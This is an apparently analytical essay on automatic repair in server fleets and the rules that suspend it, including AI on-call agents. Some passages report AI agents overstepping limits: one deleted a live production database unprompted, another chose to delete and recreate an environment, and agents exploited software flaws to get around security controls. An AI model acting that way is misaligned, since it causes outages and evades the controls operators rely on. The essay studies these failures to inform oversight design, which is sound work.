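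Chintada, Gantyat and colleagues (2026), in *ResonAct*, tried to limit hasty intervention. Their system watches other agents at work and calculates running measures, such as how often a tool fails or how often an agent is called again. A detector compares these with fixed limits at regular intervals, and a problem counts only when the detector finds it $r$ times in a row:

$$S_k = d_k \times d_{k-1} \times \cdots \times d_{k-r+1},$$

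where $d_k$ is 1 if the detector finds the problem at check $k$ and 0 if it does not. As with the water instruments, requiring repeated detections removes most random false alarms, but an observation failure that lasts for all $r$ checks passes the filter as easily as a real fault.

Once a problem is stable, a language model describes the likely cause, and either a model or a table of fixed rules chooses the response. The rules also take over when the model is unavailable or returns nothing, but they do not help when it gives a confident wrong answer. The published results do not separate responses chosen by a model from those chosen by the rules, so they do not show how well the rules work alone.

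ResonAct raised the share of completed tasks in all four tests, by 4.76 to 10 percentage points, but its detector also flagged 42% to 73% of the healthy runs. Its precision, the share of flagged runs that had really failed, was 71% to 83%, but it was this high mostly because failures were common. In the test with the highest precision, the published figures imply that about 78% of runs failed, so a detector that flagged every run would have had a precision of 78%, compared with ResonAct's 83%.

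ResonAct could tolerate this many false alarms because its response is mild. It adds advice to an agent's instructions before the next attempt, and a healthy agent that receives unnecessary advice can often still finish its task. By contrast, a controller that shut down 42% of its healthy servers would cause an outage. In the preview IBM has connected to its commercial agent platform, ResonAct detects problems and displays them on a dashboard but does not yet intervene.

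## How automatic repair makes a shared failure worse

False alarms about healthy agents were tolerable in ResonAct because it responded only with advice. A controller that removes servers reduces capacity each time it removes a healthy one, and the remaining servers have to take on the extra work. They slow down, the monitor raises alarms about them too, and the controller removes more. One false alarm rarely starts this loop, but a shared failure or an observation failure can produce enough alarms at once to start it.

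### Ten servers at 70%

Suppose ten servers share a website's traffic equally, and each runs at 70% of its capacity. If a controller removes $k$ of $N$ servers that each ran at load $u$, the load on each remaining server becomes

$$\frac{uN}{N-k}.$$

Removing two of the ten leaves eight servers at 87.5%. Removing three leaves seven at 100%, with no room for more traffic.

The trouble starts before 100% because requests have to queue. In the simplest queueing model, where requests arrive at random and vary in length, the average response time is the processing time divided by the idle share of the server's capacity. If a request takes 50 milliseconds to process on average, the model gives these figures:

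| Servers left | Load on each | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 167 ms |
| 9 | 78% | 225 ms |
| 8 | 87.5% | 400 ms |
| 7 | 100% | Grows without limit |
| 6 | 117% | Grows without limit, and faster |

Suppose a server fails its health check when its average response time exceeds 350 milliseconds. The website can lose one server and stay under the limit. If the controller removes a second, all eight remaining servers fail the check, although none is broken. Even if the controller removed only one server every 40 seconds, the website would have none left after 5 minutes and 20 seconds.

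Spare capacity delays the loop. This traffic needs nine servers to stay under the limit, so ten servers leave one spare. Fourteen servers, each running at 50%, would leave five spare.

Replacing the removed servers helps only if the replacements start quickly enough. If a new server takes five minutes to start and false alarms cause one to be removed every two minutes, an average of 2.5 servers are missing at any time, which is more than the margin of one. If the original cause was a slow database, replacing web servers may add to its load, because many programs reload their data when they start.

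The loop can also make servers alternate between healthy and failed. A server that the controller has taken out of service has no requests to answer, so it responds quickly to its next check and passes. The controller puts it back, traffic returns, and the server fails again.

### AWS's load balancers, October 2025

AWS had a version of this loop on 20 October 2025, several hours after its automation emptied the DNS record for its database service, DynamoDB. AWS says engineers had restored the record by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, but the recovery brought new problems.

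The first problem was in a program that manages AWS's physical servers. It holds a temporary lease on each one, and AWS can start new virtual machines only on servers with a current lease. Renewing a lease requires DynamoDB, so leases had lapsed during the overnight outage. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the program's machines, which cleared the queues. By 5:28 virtual machines could start again.

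Each new machine also needed network settings, and a backlog of these had built up, so some machines started without a working connection. This affected Network Load Balancer, an AWS service that spreads incoming connections over a customer's servers. A separate subsystem runs its health checks, and that subsystem put new machines into service before their network settings had fully arrived. AWS reports that some checks failed although the load balancer's own machines and the servers behind them were healthy, which makes this an observation failure for the load balancers. AWS does not say what the new machines did, but because healthy equipment failed the checks, they were probably running them.

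Health-check results alternated between pass and fail. After a failed check, the subsystem removed the machine or server from DNS so that new traffic went elsewhere, then restored it after the next successful check. These changes added load to the health-check subsystem, which slowed down until its checks ran late. The delays triggered a larger automatic response, a failover that takes a whole availability zone (a separate group of data centres within a region) out of a load balancer's service. Unlike the ten-server loop, which runs on customers' traffic, this overload came from the monitor's own output.

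Failover works when the other zones have enough spare capacity. If a customer spreads servers over three zones that each run at 60% of capacity, losing one zone raises the other two to 90%. At 70%, it raises them to 105%. AWS reports more connection errors for applications that had too little capacity left for their load.

| Time on 20 October | Event |
|---|---|
| 5:30 a.m. | Connection errors begin on some load balancers |
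| 6:52 a.m. | AWS's monitoring detects the alternating checks |
| 7:04 a.m. | Failed checks begin to trigger the termination of machines that Lambda uses internally |
| 9:36 a.m. | Engineers disable automatic failover, and healthy capacity returns |
| 10:36 a.m. | New virtual machines start normally again |
| 11:27 a.m. | Lambda has enough capacity |
| 2:09 p.m. | Engineers turn automatic failover back on |

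The engineers disabled the failover two hours and 44 minutes after detection. AWS does not explain what they tried first or how much capacity the failover had removed. Disabling it resolved the connection errors, which is good evidence that the removals were causing them.

Lambda, which runs customers' code without requiring them to manage servers, took longer to recover. A load balancer can return a healthy machine to DNS almost immediately, but a terminated machine needs a replacement, and AWS was still struggling to start new ones. Lambda's operators delayed background work so that requests with someone waiting for an answer could run first. Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, depended on both Lambda and the load balancers. Callers heard busy tones, error messages or silence, or their calls failed to connect.

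Redshift, AWS's data-warehouse service, automatically replaces the machines under a cluster when their credentials expire without renewal. During the outage it started many replacements but could not get new machines, and the half-finished repairs left clusters unable to answer queries. Engineers stopped the backlog from growing at 6:45 a.m. but did not finish restoring the clusters until 4:05 a.m. the next day.

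AWS promised to add a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks cause a failover. It also turned off the faulty DNS automation worldwide until it could fix the fault.

### The case for stopping

Outages like this are the basis of an argument that automatic repair should stop when its data are doubtful. It has four premises:

1. Removing a component helps only if that component is broken and its replacement will not have the same fault.
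2. When the monitor's data are doubtful, an alarm is weak evidence that the component is broken.
3. A wrong repair during a shared or observation failure does more harm than a delay in repairing a local fault.
4. While the controller waits, a person can find the cause before the system gets much worse.

If all four hold, the controller should stop and call someone.

The first premise is hard to dispute. The second depends on recognising doubtful data in time. AWS's health checks repeatedly failed and recovered, which is unusual for healthy machines and was a sign of doubtful data, but the automation treated each result separately. When a monitor's reading is frozen or plausible, there may be no such sign, and the argument then gives no grounds for stopping the controller.

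*Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (2026) supports the third premise with two examples. Restarting a service that holds unfinished work can corrupt that work, and rolling back a healthy copy can cut capacity just as demand rises. The paper's proposed system can therefore act, call a person, gather more evidence, or do nothing. It makes these decisions in sequence, and their total risk must stay below a limit.

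Whether a controller should attempt a repair depends on the odds that the fault is local and on how much more harm a wrong repair does than a delayed one. In the earlier example of 100 servers, three silent servers made local faults 150 times as likely as a shared event, so the controller should act unless a wrong repair does more than 150 times the harm of a delayed one. With four silent servers, the odds fell to 3.6 to 1, so the controller should stop if a wrong repair does more than 3.6 times the harm.

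Operators of large fleets can object that most alarms are local and that people respond in minutes, while a controller responds in seconds. A fleet of 100,000 servers that each fail once in 1,000 days has 100 failures a day. If each took an engineer 15 minutes, repairs would take 25 hours of work a day. Such a fleet needs automatic repair, and a rule that stopped it too readily would soon leave the staff with more repairs than they could handle.

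But the argument applies only to doubtful alarms, and most of those may not come from local faults. Five silent servers out of 100 already favoured a shared event by 14 to 1. The delay also adds little risk. If the controller for the 100 servers stopped for two hours and 44 minutes, as long as AWS's engineers took, the chance that any server would break on its own in that time would be about one in 90, and losing one would raise the load on the others from 70% to 70.7%.

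The objection is stronger for a component with no spare, such as a database with a single copy, because its failure stops the service at once. It also partly weakens the fourth premise, since people can take hours to find the cause. At AWS, though, that delay made matters worse because the automation kept removing capacity while the engineers worked.

### Tane and Hochstein on AI first responders

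In theory, a language-model agent could weaken the objection about speed, because it can investigate within minutes at any hour. Engineers disagree about whether it should also carry out the repair.

Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should respond to alerts first and call an engineer only when they meet something new, after gathering the evidence. He thinks companies set alert thresholds high mainly to avoid waking people. If an agent reads the alerts, a false alarm does almost no harm, so a company could run thousands of checks where it now runs fifty and catch small problems early. Tane is building a company on this idea, so he has a commercial interest in it.

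His claim about cost is plausible for an agent that only reads. Once the agent can restart servers, every false alarm could also lead to a wrong repair. A shared failure would also set off a large fraction of those thousands of checks at once. If each check started an investigation that queried the same log store, the agents could overload their own source of evidence, much as AWS's health checks did.

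Tane's practical advice is more cautious than his general argument. He wants most investigations to end in a proposed code change that an engineer accepts or rejects, although his diagram also allows an automatic fix. He suggests that teams start by giving an agent read access and one noisy alert, then comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks.

Hochstein (2026) replied a day later in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*. He expects some teams to follow Tane's proposal and their agents to fix many problems. He worries about the complex incident that the agents cannot handle but try to repair anyway, making it worse. People would join only after several attempts had failed. They would then have to understand both the original fault and everything the agents did, and they may have to counteract agents that are still attempting repairs.

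Hochstein thinks of an on-call agent as a control system. A controller has to be complex to handle many different situations, but that complexity makes it harder for people to understand when it goes wrong. His examples include the aviation accidents of Air France 447 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. He also refers to a talk about OpenAI's agents, which used previously unknown software flaws to get around security controls while pursuing their goals. That incident is evidence that agents can behave unexpectedly, but it doesn't show how often an on-call agent would misjudge an outage. Hochstein gives no date or probability for the incident he predicts.

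The two mainly disagree about whether an agent will know that it is stuck. In Tane's process, the agent calls a person if it decides it can't fix the problem. In Hochstein's scenario, the agent wrongly decides that it can. The evidence so far favors Hochstein on this point. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, agents often carried on despite having contradicting evidence. Claude was confident in its wrong explanation of the lost cache, so Claude would have had no reason to call anyone.

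Palcuie also worries that if agents handle the easy incidents, junior staff won't get practice on them and senior staff may lose their skills. The people who join Hochstein's incident late would then be less prepared for it as well.

### How much companies let agents do

Companies that have described their on-call agents mostly keep people in charge of repairs. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an agent used by the Amazon team that runs Kiro, a coding tool. After one alarm, the agent took 13 minutes and 35 seconds to write a diagnosis and recommend a next step, and the engineer on call made the decision. Of the agent's actions, 96.9% only read data. The article appears on Kiro's own site and promotes the product.

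At Anthropic, the engineer who built the on-call agent also runs a second agent with more freedom. It releases new features to a small share of traffic and raises or lowers that share by itself. Its mistakes are easy to reverse because it can switch the feature off.

The game publisher Krafton does not let AI take actions that are hard to undo. In TechTarget's *Datadog shops*, its engineer Junghun Kim explains that AI still makes wrong judgements during incidents, so Krafton's agents only assist people. The company's average repair time fell from 53.5 minutes in 2024 to 10.3 minutes in 2026, which Kim credits to its incident procedures rather than AI. Ten minutes is short enough for the fourth premise to be realistic in many incidents.

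*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* recommends a similar division for agents in general. The agent proposes a repair, and separate software decides whether to permit it, treating high-risk actions more strictly.

### Has it happened?

A short search of news reports and research papers found no case of an on-call agent that misread a shared failure and made it worse. This is only weak evidence that it has never happened, because few companies let agents repair live systems without approval, and those that do may not publish their failures.

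The closest documented case is still the lost cache at Anthropic. Claude repeatedly advised adding servers, but Palcuie did not add them. If Claude had been able to add them itself, the extra servers would have cost money and delayed the real repair, but they would not have reduced capacity. Restarting the existing servers could have been much worse, because it would probably have emptied the surviving caches.

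Two better-known incidents differ in that an agent ran a destructive command. Landymore, in *Amazon's Blundering AI Caused Multiple AWS Outages*, relays a Financial Times report about a 13-hour disruption in December 2025. According to the newspaper's sources, engineers let the Kiro agent make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon replied that the disruption affected one service in parts of China, that the engineer had broader permissions than usual, and that the cause was user error. An employee also told the newspaper that engineers had let an AI agent resolve an issue without intervention. The published details do not show what the agent thought was wrong, so nobody outside Amazon can tell whether it misread an alarm.

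The second incident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. IBTimes UK's *Startup Says AI Agent Went Rogue, Deleted Database, and Broke Live Systems* gives founder Jeremy Crane's account. A coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 decided by itself to fix a mismatch in login credentials, and deleted the live database in nine seconds. This left no usable backup, and the systems were down for more than 30 hours.

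Tighter permissions would probably have prevented both. They help less against the repair loop, because each step is an ordinary restart that the controller is allowed to make.

### Agents that left users worse off

*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much harm permitted repairs can do. The experiment put agents in charge of three demonstration services, such as an online shop. It injected about 60 faults over an hour, at a rising rate, then ran for another half hour. Around six faults were active at any time. The software woke the agent every two minutes and gave it the full alert history. The agent could restart or roll back services, change settings and rewrite code, while a separate program blocked forbidden operations.

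The researchers tested nine agents, each with two language models, and one program that followed fixed rules. They counted the user requests that failed or took longer than 2.5 seconds, and compared the total with a run in which nobody intervened. In the table, 100% means the total was the same as if the agent had done nothing, and higher figures are worse.

| Method | With Kimi K2.5 | With GPT-5.6 Luna |
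|---|---|---|
| RAG, which plans one repair per visit from retrieved telemetry | 150.5% | 93.5% |
| COCA, a diagnosis system with a simple repair step | 132.3% | 87.6% |
| Codex, OpenAI's coding agent | 131.7% | 85.6% |
| OpsMem, a diagnosis system with a simple repair step | 124.3% | 77.4% |
| ORBIT, which keeps a record of incidents between visits | 92.8% | 98.6% |

The fixed rules scored 111%. Of all 19 combinations, seven did worse than no action and twelve did better. ORBIT apparently made no changes to the services, yet its scores were up to seven points below 100%, so differences of that size may be chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for RAG's 50-point difference.

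No agent attempted a forbidden operation, so forbidden operations cannot explain the extra harm. RAG with Kimi K2.5 repaired none of the faults, even though only 1.5% of its actions targeted services that the fault could not have affected. Evidently, an agent can choose the right service and still make the wrong change to it.

The best method fixed only 2.4% of the faults while they were active, although several methods linked more than half of the faults to the right alerts. In one run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, found the right service but made two useless configuration changes and proposed a third change that the safety program rejected. It reached the correct rollback two minutes before the fault was due to end anyway.

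Agents did better with fewer faults at once. One agent fully handled 16.7% of faults in runs with five faults, 6.7% in runs with ten, and none in the full test. The shorter runs also differed in other ways, so the number of faults may not be the only reason. On SREGym, an earlier benchmark with one fault at a time, the best agents repaired up to 78.5%.

Doing nothing looks better in this experiment than it would in a real service, because every fault disappeared by itself after four to twelve minutes. Tian and colleagues also injected each fault into a single service. Its effects could spread to others, but no fault hit many services at once, and no healthy service had broken telemetry. The experiment therefore measured how agents handle many overlapping local faults, which is probably easier than handling Hochstein's incident.

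## Rules that suspend automatic action

Forbidding dangerous operations doesn't prevent the repair loop, so operators also use suspension rules, which stop or slow automatic action when the evidence suggests a shared failure or an observation failure. Most of these rules compare a simple count, such as the number of silent servers, missing heartbeats or recent removals, with a threshold that an engineer set in advance.

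### Node eviction in Kubernetes

When a node's heartbeats stop, the Kubernetes node controller waits 50 seconds before treating the node as unhealthy, according to *kube controller manager*, the reference for Kubernetes version 1.36 (April 2026). The controller then marks the node for eviction. Kubernetes normally waits another five minutes before evicting the programs on a marked node, which means ordering them to stop and starting replacements on other nodes. In version 1.34, Kubernetes (2025) made it a stable feature for one component to mark nodes and another to evict programs, much like a monitor and a controller.

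The suspension rule limits how fast the node controller can mark nodes. The controller checks all nodes every five seconds and puts each availability zone into one of three states, which Kubernetes' *nodelifecycle* (2025) defines:

- A zone is normal if fewer than 55% of its nodes are unhealthy, or fewer than three. The controller marks one node every ten seconds.
- A zone is partly disrupted if at least 55% of its nodes, and at least three, are unhealthy. The controller slows to one node every 100 seconds, or stops if the zone has 50 nodes or fewer.
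- A zone is fully disrupted if none of its nodes is healthy. The controller keeps marking at the normal rate if another zone still has a healthy node. If no zone has one, it stops.

Suppose some of the 100 servers fall silent at the same moment and stay silent. The three-zone cluster has zones of 34, 33 and 33 servers, each with its own state and rate. The default settings give these results:

| Cluster | Silent servers | State | Last eviction |
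|---|---|---|---|
| One zone | 1 | Normal | After 5 min 50 s |
| One zone | 40 | Normal | After 12 min 20 s |
| One zone | 54 | Normal | After 14 min 40 s |
| One zone | 55 | Partly disrupted | After 95 min 50 s |
| One zone | 100 | Fully disrupted | No evictions |
| Three zones | 40, spread evenly | Normal in each zone | After 8 min |
| Three zones | 33 of the 34 in one zone | Partly disrupted | No evictions |
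| Three zones | All 34 in one zone | Fully disrupted, others normal | After 11 min 20 s |
| Three zones | 100 | Fully disrupted in each zone | No evictions |

Forty silent servers out of a hundred don't trigger the rule in the one-zone cluster, although five were enough to favour a shared event in the earlier calculation. So Kubernetes would move the work of all forty to the other sixty and overload them.

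Kubernetes' *Nodes* explains that the rule treats zones separately because one zone can lose its connection to the controller while the others keep theirs. Operators also spread their programs over several zones so that work can move when a whole zone fails, which is why evictions continue when one zone is completely silent. In the three-zone cluster, no work moves when 33 of the 34 servers in one zone are silent, but if the last one also goes silent, Kubernetes moves all of that zone's work at the normal rate. The other 66 servers, which ran at 70% of capacity, would then need to run at 106%.

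The complete halt ends as soon as one node reports again. In the three-zone cluster, the controller would then start marking nodes in the other two zones at the normal rate, because those zones would be fully disrupted while a healthy node exists elsewhere. The five-minute wait gives those nodes time to reconnect, but a slow recovery from a network fault could still cause healthy work to be evicted.

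EKS, Amazon's managed version of Kubernetes, raises the 50-node limit to 100,000, according to AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections*. As a result, evictions in almost any partly disrupted zone stop instead of slowing down. Customers cannot change this limit or the 55% threshold.

### Eureka's 85% rule

Netflix's Eureka is an open-source registry that programs consult to find running servers. Each server sends Eureka a heartbeat every 30 seconds, and Eureka normally removes a server from its list after 90 seconds without one. Eureka also counts the heartbeats that arrived from all servers in the last minute. If the total falls below 85% of the expected number, Eureka stops removing servers for missed heartbeats until the total recovers. It still accepts new servers and answers queries, but its list may include dead servers.

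With 100 servers, Eureka should receive 200 heartbeats a minute, and it stops expiring entries when about 15 servers are silent. If 40 go silent at once, heartbeats drop to 120 a minute, usually before the first entry expires, so Eureka removes none of the servers.

The rule works poorly for small groups. If one of six servers dies, only 83% of the heartbeats arrive, so Eureka keeps the dead server on its list. This usually does little harm if the programs that use the list try another server when the first doesn't answer.

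### Load balancers that fail open

A load balancer normally sends requests only to servers that pass its health checks. If too many servers fail, it can fail open, treating every server as usable. Each request then succeeds or fails according to the real state of the server that receives it, so the load balancer does not have to determine whether the checks are wrong.

AWS's *Using load balancer target group health thresholds to improve availability* describes two load balancer thresholds, using an example of ten servers in each of three zones. When fewer than five servers in a zone are healthy, DNS stops sending new customers there. When fewer than three are healthy, the load balancer spreads any traffic still reaching the zone across all ten servers, including the unhealthy ones. Both actions end automatically when enough servers pass their health checks again. If every zone looks unhealthy,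 DNS returns the addresses of all of them, which protects customers against a configuration error.

Both thresholds default to one healthy server, so if 99 of the 100 servers failed their checks, the load balancer would send all the traffic to the last one. The default also doesn't stop the earlier loop, in which removing two of ten servers running at 70% of capacity slowed the other eight enough to fail their checks. The load balancer would fail open only after the last server failed. All ten would then share the traffic again and could recover, but the first to pass a check would bring the healthy count back to one. The load balancer might then send all the traffic to that server, and the loop could start again.

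Envoy, an open-source program that routes traffic between services, has a "panic threshold" of 50% by default. When fewer than half the servers are healthy, it sends traffic to all of them, healthy or not. In the ten-server loop, this would happen when the sixth server failed its checks. By then the load on each of the remaining servers would have reached 140%.

A better threshold is the number of servers the traffic needs. The ten-server website needed nine to keep its response time under the limit, so its load balancer should fail open when fewer than nine are healthy. If two servers are really dead, about 20% of requests will fail at first, but the other eight servers will answer in the usual 167 milliseconds. If the load balancer removes the two dead servers, the other eight will begin to fail their checks too.

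### Breakers on automatic repair

NVIDIA's NVSentinel finds faulty machines, or nodes, in clusters of graphics processors and can cordon them, which means Kubernetes places no new work there. Its suspension rule counts its own cordons, whereas the Kubernetes rule counts unhealthy nodes. According to NVIDIA's *Circuit Breaker*, the rule guards against a badly configured health check, a temporary infrastructure problem or a software bug that makes healthy nodes look faulty.

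The breaker trips when NVSentinel has cordoned 50% of the cluster's GPU nodes within five minutes, or 50 of the 100 servers. NVSentinel then starts no new repairs but finishes those already under way. The health readings keep updating, but NVSentinel stops acting on them, so a node can recover and still receive no new work.

The breaker never resets itself. NVIDIA's *Runbook* tells staff to find and fix the cause, then return the recovered nodes to service by hand. They must also choose whether to replay or discard the health reports that piled up in the meantime. If they replay them, NVSentinel processes the reports it missed, but these may trip the breaker again. If they discard them, it starts from the latest report.

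In a cluster with one or two GPU nodes, the first cordon trips the breaker because one node is at least half the cluster. NVIDIA advises operators to turn the breaker off on single-node clusters. On clusters of two to nine nodes, they can raise the threshold to 100%.

Amazon EKS can also reboot or replace faulty nodes automatically, though this feature was off by default in AWS's *NodeRepairConfig* (2025). According to AWS's *Automatically repair nodes in EKS clusters*, operators can set a number or percentage of unhealthy nodes above which repair stops. They can also limit how many nodes EKS repairs at once.

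EKS also ignores some alarms, however many there are. AWS's *Detect node health issues and enable automatic node repair* explains that EKS does not react when a node reports a shortage of memory or disk space, because the cause is often a program running on the node and not the node itself. This would help in the earlier example of an update that leaks memory, since replacing the servers would not fix the update. But if a server runs so low on memory that it stops sending heartbeats, EKS may treat it as a failed node.

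Medik8s, an open-source project, offers a similar repair program for any Kubernetes cluster. Operators set a minimum number or percentage of healthy nodes, and the program starts no new repairs while the cluster has fewer. The project says the rule is for failures that appear to take out much of a cluster but are actually in or near the control plane, the software that manages the nodes.

The program also stops repairing newly unhealthy nodes during an upgrade, when nodes restart in turn and the others may become overloaded. It detects upgrades only on OpenShift, Red Hat's version of Kubernetes. Elsewhere, staff have to pause repairs by hand.

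### Limits on the rate and the total

A rate limit applies before anyone knows whether a failure is shared. It allows every repair but slows them down, which gives people time to notice a mistake. If a service can lose $s$ servers safely and people need time $t$ to step in, the controller should remove servers no faster than

$$r = \frac{s}{t}.$$

In the queueing model from the earlier example, 82 of the 100 servers are enough to keep the average response time under 350 milliseconds, so the system can lose 18. A controller that removes one server every ten seconds would exceed that limit three minutes after its first removal. If people need two hours and 44 minutes to intervene, as AWS's engineers did in October 2025, the controller should remove at most one server about every nine minutes. This would still allow about 158 removals a day, far more than necessary for 100 servers that each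 fail once every three years. The "velocity control" that AWS promised after that outage is a similar limit.

A rate limit does not cap the total. NVIDIA's *Fault Quarantine Configuration* gives the example of a 300-node cluster whose breaker trips at five cordons in five minutes. NVSentinel could cordon the whole cluster in about six hours without tripping the breaker by cordoning four nodes in every window. At the default setting, it could cordon 49 of the 100 servers, wait until they left the window, cordon another 49, and finish in a little over ten minutes.

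NVIDIA has therefore added a separate cap on the number of nodes that NVSentinel can hold out of service at once. This limit is off by default and ignores nodes that staff or other programs have cordoned, so the total out of service can still exceed the cap.

Kubernetes has another cap, called a disruption budget, that counts copies of a program instead of machines. If a program should have five copies and its budget requires four, Kubernetes lets staff remove one copy for maintenance but not two at the same time. Karpenter's *Disruption* describes a similar budget for Karpenter, which adds and removes machines automatically.

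### Holding the last known state for a limited time

A fail-static design keeps the last known good state when fresh information is missing or doubtful. Kubernetes does this by leaving programs on a marked node for five minutes before evicting them. AWS's *Best practices for stability through network disconnections* shows how an operator can extend the delay to 30 minutes for a particular program. With the longer delay, however, a program on a server that has died also waits 30 minutes to be replaced.

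The time limit matters because the last known state becomes less reliable with age. If each server fails on its own once every three years, the chance that at least one of the 100 fails is about 0.2% during a 30-minute hold and about 50% over a week.

AWS also suggests a controller that checks the program's own measurements when Kubernetes marks a node for eviction. If the program is still working, the controller removes the mark. The check must use a route that the network fault did not cut, or it will fail for the same reason as the heartbeats.

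A server that has lost contact with Kubernetes cannot receive the order to stop its programs, so they keep running until contact returns, even after Kubernetes has marked them as terminating. In the meantime, two copies of a program may be running when there should be only one. Medik8s warns that this can corrupt data in some programs, and its repair program first makes sure the old server is in a safe state.

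Other software can also defeat the suspension. Cilium, a networking program that many clusters use, includes its connection to Kubernetes in its own health check. AWS reports that Cilium restarts continuously during a disconnection, which can stop it from announcing the addresses of healthy programs. Version 1.17 added an optional fix. In Facebook's 2021 outage, its DNS servers similarly stopped announcing their own addresses when they lost contact with the data centers.

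### Dependency monitors in FIRE

*FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a suspension rule for a different kind of automatic action. Meta tests changes to its recommendation software by sending recorded customer requests to the new code. This code calls some services that real customers also use, so a bad experiment can damage those services.

In one case, an experiment replayed requests that repeatedly triggered a hidden timeout bug in a shared ranking service and crashed its workers, the machines that handle requests. The crash reports showed which service was failing but not which experiment was causing the failures. Staff had to separate the experiment's requests from the others before they could stop it.

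Meta's platform now runs a dependency monitor beside each experiment where suitable signals exist. The monitor has one or more detectors, and each follows these steps:

1. Record the current state of the shared service as a baseline and set a violation count to zero.
2. Ignore all readings during a warm-up period while the experiment settles.
3. Check the service at regular intervals against the baseline and fixed limits.
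4. Add one to the count after a violation, or reset it to zero after a normal reading.
5. Cancel the experiment when the count reaches the threshold.

A detector stops checking after a set time, so a long experiment may lose its protection. If the service is already failing when the detector records the baseline, later failures may look normal, and only the fixed limits can catch them. Nadgowda and colleagues do not publish the warm-up times or thresholds.

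Some detectors monitor only the health of the shared service. They can stop an experiment when the service is unstable, but they can't show that the experiment caused the instability. Other detectors search the service's error records for requests from a given experiment, so the platform can stop one faulty experiment and leave the rest running.

Over three months, the monitors cancelled about 5% of the experiments on one ranking service, accounting for 87% of all cancellations there. The detector for crashes in a shared prediction service triggered about 81% of the monitors' cancellations, but it does not identify the experiment responsible. One disturbance can cancel several experiments at once, so some of the cancelled experiments may have been harmless, though the paper doesn't report how many.

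In a separate 16-day sample, health detectors made 534 cancellations, at a median of 62 seconds after the first violation. Detectors that identify the experiment made 14, at a median of 121 seconds. These times don't include the delay between the start of a fault and the first violation.

A monitor cannot prevent immediate damage, such as an invalid request disabling a worker. Meta therefore also restricts what experiments can reach. When resources allow, it sends an experiment's requests to a copy of the service. Otherwise it may send them to a small group of the service's workers, so a crash stays within that group unless it spreads through shared state. Over 90 days, the copies of the ranking service had more than 200,000 abnormal worker exits, many of them repeats of the same crash. These exits did not directly affect the workers that served customers.

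### The thresholds compared

| Rule | Default threshold | Effect on the 100 servers | Reset | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes, one zone | 55% or all nodes unhealthy | Slows evictions at 55 silent, stops them at 100 | Automatic | April 2026 |
| Kubernetes, three zones | The same in each zone | Stops evictions in a zone at 19 silent, unless the whole zone is silent | Automatic | April 2026 |
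| Amazon EKS eviction, one zone | 55% of nodes unhealthy | Stops evictions at 55 silent | Automatic | Undated |
| Eureka | Heartbeats below 85% of expected | Stops removals at about 15 silent | Automatic | Long-standing default |
| AWS target groups | Fewer than 1 healthy server | Fail open when all 100 fail checks | Automatic | Undated |
| Envoy | Below 50% healthy | Fails open when 51 fail checks | Automatic | Long-standing default |
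| NVSentinel | 50% of nodes cordoned in five minutes | Stops new repairs at 50 cordons | Manual | Undated |
| EKS node repair | Set by the operator | Depends on the setting | When enough nodes are healthy | December 2025 |
| Medik8s | Set by the operator | Depends on the setting | When enough nodes are healthy | Undated |
| FIRE | Repeated violations, number unpublished | Not applicable | The experiment ends | 2026 |

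All of these rules except FIRE are based on the assumption that when many components seem to fail together, a shared failure or an observation failure is more likely than many separate faults. The odds strongly support this at the default thresholds. Even on a busy day, when each server was ten times more likely to fail alone, nine silent servers were enough to make a shared event the more likely explanation.

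The assumption is weaker in a small cluster, where one fault can be a large share of the total, and in a cascade, which may start with a local fault. Stopping automatic action is still usually right in a cascade because further removals would add to the load.

The rules are much less useful below their thresholds. None of the defaults in the table is triggered by a power failure that takes a rack of ten servers offline, or by a bad update that has reached only ten servers so far. The leaking update could bring down servers one at a time over an afternoon, with each replacement arriving before the next failure, so the count would never rise. A rule that also checked racks and software versions could catch some of these cases, but none of the defaults does.

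Neither Kubernetes nor NVIDIA derives its default threshold from failure rates. High thresholds may be a cautious choice for software that must run in clusters of every size. An operator with records of past outages could choose a lower threshold. For the 100 servers in one zone, setting the Kubernetes threshold to 10% would slow evictions to one every 100 seconds once ten servers stopped reporting.

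The rules also can't distinguish a bad update from a broken connection to the controller, so a person or another program has to find out which one it is.

### Testing a rule by hiding healthy servers

The most direct test is to cut healthy servers off from the monitor and check whether the controller leaves them alone. AWS did this for Kubernetes on EKS by disconnecting nodes from the control plane. It published the results it expects, based on what it observed:

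| What AWS disconnected | Result |
|---|---|
| Every node | No evictions, and programs kept running |
| A whole zone, with other zones healthy | Evictions went ahead |
| At least 55% of a zone, but not all of it | No evictions, with occasional exceptions |
| Less than 55% of a zone | Evictions after about 5 min 40 s |
| A node that also restarted | Its programs could not start until it reconnected |

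The exceptions in the third row occurred when Kubernetes marked a node for eviction before enough others had stopped reporting to reach 55%. The later suspension did not remove that mark, so Kubernetes still evicted the node's programs. AWS links to two Kubernetes project reports about disconnections, both of which the project closed without changing the software.

The restart in the last row shows a limit of fail-static designs. A node that loses contact with the control plane keeps running its programs, but if it then restarts, it has to get its list of programs from the control plane. A healthy server can therefore come back with nothing running, and staff cannot start its programs by hand with the usual local tools.

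AWS's documentation is inconsistent about the second row. Its best-practices guide states that Kubernetes cancels evictions when every node in a zone is unreachable, without limiting this to single-zone clusters. According to Kubernetes' documentation and AWS's disconnection guide, evictions go ahead if another zone has healthy nodes. An operator could check which applies to a particular cluster by disconnecting one zone for longer than six minutes.

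AWS warns that it used one application, one cluster configuration and a subset of the available plugins, and it does not publish how many times it ran each test. The results are good evidence of how the rule works but not of how often it fails.

Some test modes leave out the suspension rule. NVSentinel has a dry-run mode that records which nodes it would cordon without cordoning them. Earlier versions counted these simulated cordons, so a dry run could trip the breaker. The current version does not create the breaker during a dry run, so a dry run can test the health checks but not the breaker. NVIDIA also offers a demonstration that injects faults on an ordinary computer without GPUs and follows them through to the cordon. An operator could test the breaker there by injecting enough faults to pass its threshold.

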